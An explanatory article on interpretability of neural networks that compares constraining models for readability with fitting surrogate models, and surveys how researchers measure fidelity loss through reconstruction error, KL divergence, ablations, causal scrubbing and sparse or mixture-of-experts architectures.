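# What legibility constraints cost in fidelity, for neural networks and their surrogates

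## Constraints for human readers and the two things they can cost

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Anyone with a copy can look up every number in it, but that seldom helps, because a large model has billions of them and none is labeled. One remedy is to restrict the network's form, for example by letting only a few units be active at once, setting most of the numbers to zero, or making every decision pass through a layer of named concepts. A legibility constraint is any such restriction that developers place on a model, or on a stand-in for the model, so that people can understand it.

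Developers can apply a legibility constraint to the model itself, which may make it less capable. Or they can leave the original model unconstrained and fit a second, more readable model, called a surrogate, to it. The original model then keeps all its ability, but the surrogate may compute something different, which is a loss of fidelity.

### What a transformer computes

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and brings in a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector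 by a table of numbers, applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and multiplies the result by a second table.

The weights are the entries of these tables. Training sets them, and they don't change with the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes at an internal point for a particular input. A neuron is a single coordinate in the middle of an MLP block.

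Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its result to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the update for layer *l* in two lines:

x_mid = x_l + attention(x_l)

x_(l+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The state at any depth is therefore the input vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, and after the last layer the model converts that state into a score for each possible next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this additive structure among the reasons transformers suit close analysis, because one can ask what each component contributed. A person may still be unable to read that contribution.

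The easiest network to read would have one neuron per concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, report that some neurons in the models they studied are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to only one concept, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, are more usual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

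The leading explanation is superposition. On this account, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in the space of activations, and it stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*. Three arrows on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart, represent red, green and blue, so three features share two dimensions. Any colour is the sum of the arrows in the right amounts. Equal amounts of all three cancel out, so a dark red (one third red, nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). If no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients, each point represents only one colour, but salmon and white, which need all three, can no longer be represented. Superposition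 therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that overlapping directions appeared as they made the features sparser, though they were cautious about how much of this carries over to real models.

The overlap makes individual coordinates hard for a human to interpret. On the colour sheet, the horizontal coordinate rises with red and falls with both green and blue, so anyone who looks at that coordinate alone sees a mixture. The residual stream's coordinates are also arbitrary. One could apply an invertible transformation to them, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different numbers inside.

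### Constraining the model, or fitting a surrogate to it

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, consider a constraint on the model itself. Without defining interpretability, they suppose only that someone has marked certain models in a large class as readable, and that training must choose among those. The best readable model cannot outperform the best model in the whole class, because the class includes it, so the constraint can reduce capability. The model people read is then the same one that runs. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes an example from language modelling, a design that splits the residual stream to keep computation derived from the token itself separate from computation derived from context.

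With a surrogate, the original model *f* is already finished. The task is to pick a readable model *g* that minimises

discrepancy(g, f) + λ × complexity(g)

Discrepancy is how far *g* departs from *f* on a chosen set of inputs. Complexity is a count of whatever makes *g* hard to understand, such as the nodes of a decision tree, the nonzero weights or the active units. The number λ sets how much extra discrepancy is acceptable for each unit of complexity removed. Suppose that discrepancy is the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers, and complexity is the number of nodes in a tree. At λ = 0.005, an extra node is worth adding only if it reduces disagreement by at least half a percentage point. A larger λ gives a smaller tree and a worse match, and at λ = 0 complexity is ignored. No single value of λ is correct, because the choice depends on how much the reader can absorb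 and how much error is acceptable for the purpose.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the LIME method for explaining single predictions, has an early version of this objective that gives more weight to discrepancies on inputs near the one being explained. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) state the general form, with λ, in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. The objective does not include the correct answers to the task, so a surrogate that corrects one of the original model's mistakes scores worse for doing so.

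Researchers began extracting readable rules from small neural networks at the end of the 1980s, long before transformers. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction. TREPAN builds the tree from data labeled by the network. Deep in the tree, where few real examples remain, it generates artificial inputs that fit the path so far, so that it chooses every question using at least 1,000 cases. It expands whichever node offers the largest gain in agreement with the network, and in these experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes. Craven and Shavlik also trained ordinary trees directly on the data with a standard algorithm, C4.5, so one experiment shows both kinds of loss.

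| Task | Network: accuracy | Tree trained on the data: accuracy | Tree extracted from the network: accuracy | Extracted tree: agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Using a tree trained on the data in place of the network lowers accuracy by 3.0 to 13.5 points. Using the extracted tree to explain the network gives an output different from the network's in 4% to 14% of cases. In the promoter row, the extracted tree is only 3.0 points less accurate than the network, yet the two disagree on 14.3% of cases, so comparing accuracy alone would miss most of the difference. Because there are only two possible answers, one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. The network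 alone is right in roughly 8.7% of cases and the tree alone in roughly 5.7%.

Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that when a network makes an error, the rules extracted from it can either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. He concluded that researchers had confused the goal of obtaining an accurate model that people can read, which should be judged on accuracy, with the goal of finding out how a given network works, which should be judged on fidelity. A surrogate that outperforms its network is a poor guide to that network's failings. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley found the same confusion in later work on agents that act in an environment, where researchers would fit a surrogate to agree with the agent and then grade it on how well it performed the task.

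### The same answers by different steps

Behavioural fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the original model's on a stated set of inputs. The percentages in the last column of the table are the simplest measure of it, though finer ones exist. Mechanistic fidelity is how closely the surrogate's intermediate steps match those the original model uses to reach its output.

A surrogate can match a system's outputs without matching how the system computes them, as two ways of sorting the list 4, 3, 2, 1 show. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it to the front, which gives 1, 3, 2, 4. It then swaps the next smallest into second place, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort cuts the list in half and sorts each half, which gives 3, 4, 1, 2, and then merges the halves into 1, 2, 3, 4. The two procedures return the same output for every list of numbers, so their behavioural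 fidelity to each other is perfect. But an engineer who used selection sort as a surrogate for a merge-sort machine would predict that stopping the machine after its first stage leaves the smallest number at the front, when the 1 is actually in third place. The engineer could rely on the surrogate to predict the machine's final outputs, but could be wrong about the effects of interrupting, damaging or repairing it.

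Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses the sorting comparison to raise a doubt about the sparse surrogates that researchers fit to parts of language models. He adds that two sorting algorithms forced to match in memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm, which is a reason to check surrogates at many internal points. Such checks are only a partial safeguard, because in a small constructed case he found that a surrogate for a single layer had memorised one frequently repeated input, although the layer itself treated that input like any other.

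The best-known real dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, included race as a variable, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can reproduce the scores through race even if the original never uses it. She could not show that COMPAS ignores race, because the model is secret, but she argues that a surrogate that matches its scores well does not establish whether COMPAS uses race.

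Rudin also argues that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. That seems too strong for behavioural fidelity. Dziugaite and colleagues distinguish a function from how it is written, and point out that a short logical formula can be rewritten as a very long one with the same outputs. A readable surrogate could therefore match an unreadable original on every input. Rudin's argument is much stronger for fidelity to the model's steps, because a surrogate that reproduced every step of an unreadable model would be just as unreadable. Any useful surrogate has to merge or drop some steps.

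### Whether there has to be a price

Rudin argues mainly against the belief that readable models must be less accurate, which she calls a myth. She reports that in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset, and that reading the models and correcting the data brought larger gains. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs.

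Others interpret the evidence differently. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) says that readable models sometimes perform as well as less readable ones, but more often perform worse on complicated tasks. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) judge that single decision trees are rarely competitive on such tasks, even when an exact method finds the best possible tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) agrees with Rudin on the general question but concedes that accuracy almost always falls as models become sparser, particularly when they are very small. This concession matters a great deal for neural networks, because sparsity is one of the most common legibility constraints.

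Dziugaite and colleagues explain how both camps can be right. A trained model's error is the error of the best model in the permitted class plus the additional error from training on limited data. Narrowing the class can raise the first part but never lower it, and often reduces the second, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit noise. When data is scarce, the reduction can outweigh the increase, making the readable model more accurate. With abundant data, there is little additional error to reduce, so little offsets any increase caused by the constraint.

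How much harm a constraint does depends on the task. Suppose a layer has to replace each number in a list with its absolute value. Two neurons per number can do this exactly, using the formula |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and each neuron reads only one input. Limiting every neuron to one input does no harm here, because each output depends on only one number. But under the same rule, no single neuron can detect when two inputs are both large.

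Training may also fail to find a readable model that exists. Dziugaite and colleagues cite a class of short logical formulas that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn in their short form, although an efficient algorithm can learn the long equivalents. Something similar may have happened with the heart-disease data. TREPAN's trees reached 81.8% accuracy, while an algorithm that used the same kind of questions but learned from the patient data alone reached 74.6% with somewhat larger trees. The second algorithm missed smaller, more accurate trees, so part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from readability came from a failed search.

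Most of this evidence comes from tabular data whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or number of arrests. Language models instead learn from large amounts of raw text, so there is less overfitting for a constraint to reduce. If they also rely on superposition, limiting each neuron to one feature without widening the layer forces the network to drop features it would otherwise have kept. A wider layer can recover some of them, but it uses more memory and computation.

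## How the loss of fidelity is measured

Researchers usually test a surrogate for part of a language model by running the original model, replacing the activations at one point with the surrogate's version, and then running the remaining layers. They can compare the activations at that point or the model's final predictions with the originals. Most published figures are for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct an activation from a few entries of a large learned dictionary, or transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, also with few active units.

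### Error at the splice and error at the output

At the splice, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the surrogate's version, μ is the average activation, and the sums run over the test inputs. A perfect surrogate scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Some papers, including *Aligned Training* (2026), report explained variance instead, which is 1 − FVU.

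FVU counts every difference by its size, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers read only the second. A surrogate that copies the first and replaces the second with its average has an FVU of 0.01, yet it has lost everything that affects the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a milder case in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They kept only the most active MLP neurons for each token and trained one linear map to correct the result. This surrogate matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although its FVU was much higher. Adding more correction terms lowered the FVU but did not improve its predictions, so some of what transcoders reproduce seems not to affect the model's predictions.

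KL divergence measures the error at the output. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the spliced model gives q₁, q₂ and so on, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The loss of fidelity can be measured by the KL divergence between the network's output probabilities and the surrogate's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so errors on different inputs can't cancel out. They can cancel in a comparison of average loss, where a surrogate that does worse than the network on some tokens and better on others may appear to match it.

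A cruder measure is the share of inputs on which both models have the same most probable token. It doesn't always track KL. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the surrogate gives them 60% and 40%, the top predictions agree, but the KL is 0.23 nats. If the original gives them 51% and 49% and the surrogate gives them 49% and 51%, the top predictions differ, but the KL is less than 0.001 nats. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for one replacement model, and concludes that a poor surrogate can't explain why a certain type of circuit was not found in the original. That level of agreement isn't enough to support the conclusion, because a surrogate can choose the same tokens through different steps.

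All these measures are averages over a test set, so they also hide rare failures. If a surrogate has a KL of 5 nats on one input in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its average KL is 0.005 nats.

### How much of the model's ability survives

A KL of 0.2 nats means little to most readers, so many papers convert the damage into a percentage. They start from the model's loss, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next). "Loss recovered" places the spliced model on a scale between the original and a model in which the activations at the splice are all zero:

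loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with surrogate) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

In an invented example, the original loss is 2.0 nats, the loss with the surrogate is 2.2, and the loss with the layer zeroed is 10.0. The surrogate recovers 7.8 of the 8.0 nats lost by zeroing the layer, or 97.5%. But guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the zeroed model is nearly useless and almost any surrogate would score well against it. Against a milder baseline of 3.0 nats, the same surrogate would score 80%.

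The score also saturates. In one set of results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on a random 5% of the data and one trained on all of it both recovered 96.1% of the loss, though they differed on several other tests of their features.

A more telling conversion asks how much less training would have done the same damage. Suppose that the loss of models in this invented family follows a scaling law,

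loss = 1.7 + a × C^(−0.15)

where C is training compute, a is a constant and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. The original is 0.3 nats above the floor and the spliced model is 0.5 above it. The ratio of the two amounts of compute is therefore (0.5 / 0.3)^(1/0.15), or about 30. The surrogate that recovered 97.5% of the loss has left a model no better than one trained with a thirtieth of the compute. The answer depends heavily on the floor, which researchers have to estimate. With a floor of 1.5, it would be about 9.

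Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, argued for this measure and applied it to GPT-4. They spliced an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into the model, five sixths of the way through its layers. The SAE scored 98.2% against the zero baseline, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), described this as roughly 10 times less compute.

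Later figures of this kind are scarce. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give some for a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and they know of no earlier one except OpenAI's. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which have any effect, and trains a second network to predict how important each piece is for each input. An average of about 205 pieces matter at each token. They convert loss into compute by finding the point in the original model's training at which it reached the same loss.

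| Pieces in use | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each piece at a random strength, no lower than its predicted importance | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% comes from running every piece at once, which is no easier to read than the original model. The sparse versions that a person might study recover 8% to 12%. That is close to the GPT-4 figure, but the comparison is loose because Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the layers of a very small model, while OpenAI replaced the activations at a single point in a very large one.

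### Close to the model, far from the truth

Fidelity to a model is also easy to mistake for a grasp of whatever makes the model good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained networks to predict a number, fitted a linear surrogate to each network's predictions, and defined a linearity score:

λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's predictions)

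On medical insurance cost data, λ was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Eshbaugh also scored each model on the real costs using R², the share of variance a model explains. The network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, but the surrogate scored only 0.67. A linear surrogate can't reproduce the nonlinear part of the network's function, which gave the network its advantage over the ordinary linear model. Errors copied from the network would explain why the surrogate scored below the ordinary linear model.

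The difference in error between surrogate and network can change sign while fidelity stays about the same. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of areas by income. In areas with similar incomes, λ was about 0.65, and the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's. In the richest tenth, λ was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was 0.086 smaller because the network was much less accurate there. These results don't make λ a bad measure of fidelity, but anyone who used the surrogate to explain why the network predicts well would be studying the part of the network that matters least for its accuracy.

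### Removing parts and swapping activations

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) adds a check that lies between comparing outputs and examining internals. Researchers delete one part of the input at a time and see whether each deletion affects the surrogate and the original model alike. The check needs only output probabilities, so it works even on models whose internals are secret. With access to the internals, researchers can intervene on the original model directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that evidence from these interventions is partly independent of the surrogate, because a surrogate with the wrong steps will tend to predict effects that do not appear.

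The basic intervention is ablation, which removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average value. Researchers use it to test a circuit, a small subset of a model's parts thought to carry out some task. Ablating the circuit should ruin performance on the task if the circuit is necessary, and ablating everything else should leave performance intact if the circuit is sufficient.

Both tests can fail when a network has backup parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a tiny network in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating either node alone to zero doesn't change the output, so testing one node at a time finds neither necessary. Each node is also sufficient without the other, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly, and preferring small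 circuits doesn't decide between {A} and {B}. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out {B}, because the network then outputs 1 while {B} gives 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves the circuit that contains both.

Even a clear result depends on details that papers often leave unstated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the performance metric and the set of reference inputs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a study of single attention heads in GPT-2 small, adds that accuracy can't show damage on a task the model already fails. It recommends using a continuous metric that can still rise or fall, and comparing the head with matched heads on data that weren't used to choose it.

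Zeroing an activation is a particularly awkward choice because it may give later layers a value they never normally receive. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the claim worth testing is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model could do without it. The natural test is to replace the component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input, which keeps the values realistic but removes their connection with the current input.

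Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about a model by swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. Suppose a model receives three numbers and someone claims that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. If the claim is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) could be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation could come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, making every swap the hypothesis permits, and compares the scrubbed model's average performance with the original's. A large drop means the hypothesis left out something that affects performance.

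Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis, as Redwood Research acknowledges. A hypothesis that every detail of the model matters passes trivially, because it permits no disruptive swaps. The test is still hard to pass in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits fall short of this standard, and relies on mean ablation instead. It argues that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit's performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to overstate how well the circuit performs. That is plausible on average, but the argument is weaker when someone has searched through many circuits for one that scores well.

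Bushnaq and colleagues also let an adversary choose the ablations, using an optimiser that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose partial removal does the most harm. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The pieces are therefore unimportant under most ablations but not all. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness to such a search is desirable, so it is unclear how much of this loss of fidelity counts against the decomposition.

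### Comparing local sensitivities

A Jacobian is a table in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when input j changes slightly. Two layers can give the same output for an input and still have different Jacobians at that input, which suggests that they compute the output differently.

In Olah's toy example, the original layer takes absolute values, so each output depends only on its own input. The repeated input has a 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. A surrogate could handle it entirely with one memorised feature, which responds to the sum of those three values and writes to all three outputs. Its answer would be exactly right, but each of those outputs would depend on all three inputs. To compare the layer with the surrogate, we can make a table for each of how strongly every output depends on every input. A common score is the cosine similarity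 of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. For the first three places, the score is 0.58.

Full Jacobians take a lot of computation in a large model. Olah suggests multiplying the model's Jacobian and the surrogate's by the same random vector and comparing the results. On average, this gives the squared difference between the Jacobians, up to a constant. When he penalised that difference during training, the memorised feature disappeared. But a surrogate can lower the penalty without becoming more faithful by adding features with large weights that barely activate, since these change its Jacobian and contribute almost nothing to its output.

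The scores for real transcoders are low. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of it came from features that closely copy single neurons, and the other features alone reached only 0.05. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that the match appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. They point out that a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while an MLP block can respond in many more.

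It is hard to say how bad 0.3 is, because no one has established what score would be good enough. A perfect match may not be the right goal, since Olah expects superposition to blur the original's Jacobian with many small sensitivities that no one needs to explain. The cosine also does not depend on overall scale, so a surrogate ten times as sensitive as the original could still score 1. Jacobians describe only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether their surrogates respond correctly to larger interventions.

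### Random networks and the choice of questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The standard analysis had made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. The paper asks interpretability researchers for a similar control. Run the method on the trained network, run it again on B copies with random weights, and compute

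p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies of the network, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If a method finds equally convincing explanations in the random copies, it has shown little about what the network learned.

The paper tried this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. For estimating a place's coordinates from its name, the trained layers were clearly ahead of the random ones by the end of the network. Probes could already estimate the coordinates from the word vectors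 that enter the model (R² of about 0.45), and the random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end.

A probe that fails the control may still be right about what the activations contain. Random layers pass on much of the information in their input, so the probe may be detecting real information that training did not put there. Likewise, a surrogate could be perfectly faithful to a random network, since a random network still computes a function. The control is a check on claims about learned mechanisms, and the paper calls it a low bar.

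Its larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a surrogate that answers causal questions about a network, such as what the output would be if a given activation had the value v. Researchers choose a distribution of questions μ, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

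This measure resembles the discrepancy that a surrogate minimises, except that the questions can include interventions as well as ordinary inputs. The ordinary sufficiency test of the two-node network includes only the question of what the output is for each input, which is why three circuits tie. If at least one permitted explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Geiger (2025) offers a more general theory, causal abstraction, that also covers ablation-style methods, causal scrubbing and SAEs.

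The framework doesn't determine which questions to ask. Someone could choose questions on which their preferred explanation scores best, and the paper requires only that they disclose the choice. One demanding choice is to ask about experiments that weren't used to develop the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

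## Making each unit stand for one concept

To make each unit stand for one concept, developers have to undo superposition. They can push the network towards one concept per unit during training, or train it as usual and then fit a dictionary that re-expresses its activations in units of that kind.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the data contain five features, each either present or absent. With one feature per neuron, the layer keeps two and loses three. It could instead represent all five as arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later layer measures how far the activation points along that feature's arrow. When only one feature is present, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a threshold of 0.4 picks out the right one.

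The later layer would misread some combinations of features. With the arrows numbered 1 to 5 around the circle, if features 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add up to one of length 0.62 that points exactly along arrow 2. The later layer would detect feature 2, which is absent, and miss features 1 and 3.

Sharing neurons among features reduces errors when the features are rare. Suppose a layer has two neurons for five features, each present on 1% of inputs independently of the others. If each neuron represents one feature, the layer misses a feature on about 3% of inputs. If the features share the neurons, the layer can go wrong only when two or more features occur together, which happens on about 0.1% of inputs. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) points to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, for limits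 on how many features can share a space this way.

The advantage disappears when features vary on every input. For five independent quantities with equal variance, a linear readout of two numbers can recover at most two fifths of the total variance, whether the layer stores two of the quantities perfectly or a blurred version of all five. If two of the quantities matter more than the rest, storing only those two works better.

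Real layers could lose much more than three features out of five. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical results suggesting that an MLP of width d can compute with up to about d² features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, that limit is on the order of a million features, compared with 1,000 if each neuron stands for one feature. Trained networks may use far fewer than the limit.

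### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition by changing the simple function that an MLP applies to its neurons. Their replacement, called SoLU, is

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is a softmax, which turns the neurons' values into positive shares that add up to 1. Each neuron's value is multiplied by its share, so large values suppress small ones. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) barely changes, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature spread over many neurons therefore comes out much weaker than one on a single neuron, which should encourage features to line up with neurons.

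Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed almost all of this loss by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after the SoLU. With this change, models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models at most 5% larger or smaller.

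Evaluators spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at passages that activated it strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as readable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the readable share rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the gain shrank, but they raise the possibility that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

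LayerNorm probably brought some of the superposition back, so SoLU's readable neurons may involve a tradeoff even though they appear not to. SoLU shrinks a pattern that is spread thinly over many neurons, and if nothing stronger is present, LayerNorm enlarges it again. Later layers can then use information that is barely visible where people inspect the neurons. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, its weak activations were much more likely to involve unrelated text. He sorted the examples informally and knew which were which, but the difference was large.

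Performance recovered once the model could use superposition again, and Elhage and colleagues took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition. They later became more pessimistic about their readability test because it looks only at strong activations. A neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several others when weakly active, and SoLU may have encouraged this pattern.

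### More neurons, with fewer active

Another option is to give the network enough neurons that it has less need to share them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on synthetic children's stories. They varied the width of the MLP layers and the number of neurons, K, that could be active for each token. The layer computes every neuron's value, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. The resulting losses roughly follow the formula

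loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of MLP neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

The main model is sparse, with 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer active. To score readability, GPT-4o mini described a neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge which of 20 new passages would activate it. The sparse model scored 86.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. An unconstrained model with the same loss scored 60.5%, and one of the same width scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width.

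Matching the unconstrained model's loss required an MLP eight times as wide. Because the layer computes all 8,192 values before discarding most of them, the extra width takes more computation as well as more memory. Korznikov and colleagues also trained an unconstrained MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. That fits the idea that polysemantic neurons result from compression, though a model of children's stories has far fewer concepts to store than a general one.

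Mixture-of-experts models split an MLP layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token, so the layer can be wide without running in full. Developers mostly adopt this design for efficiency, but *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that it also makes neurons easier to interpret. Neurons inside experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLPs, and the difference grew as routers used a smaller share of the experts.

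Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, pushed this further with a model called MoE-X. Its experts use ReLU, which leaves many neurons at exactly zero, and its router favours experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons. They report lower loss than GPT-2 and more readable features than SAEs produce. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this doesn't show that the method would preserve performance in a current model. In their preliminary experiments on chess, sparser activations usually made neurons better indicators of the board state, but the sparsest setting was not always the best.

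How much fidelity such a design loses depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), each expert reads the whole residual stream but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates, so experts in the same layer can't write over one another. The researchers trained this design alongside an ordinary dense model and a standard mixture of experts, each on 10 billion tokens and with similar computation per token. Their readability score measures how much better a coordinate's own description fits it than a description taken from another coordinate.

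| Design | Parameters | Loss (nats) | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| One coordinate per expert | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The readable design seems to improve both loss and readability over the dense model, but it has over twice as many parameters. The standard mixture of experts gains far more from the same kind of routing. The readable design's loss is about 0.20 nats higher than that model's, which makes its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 22% higher. The standard model's extra parameters and 3% more computation may explain part of this difference.

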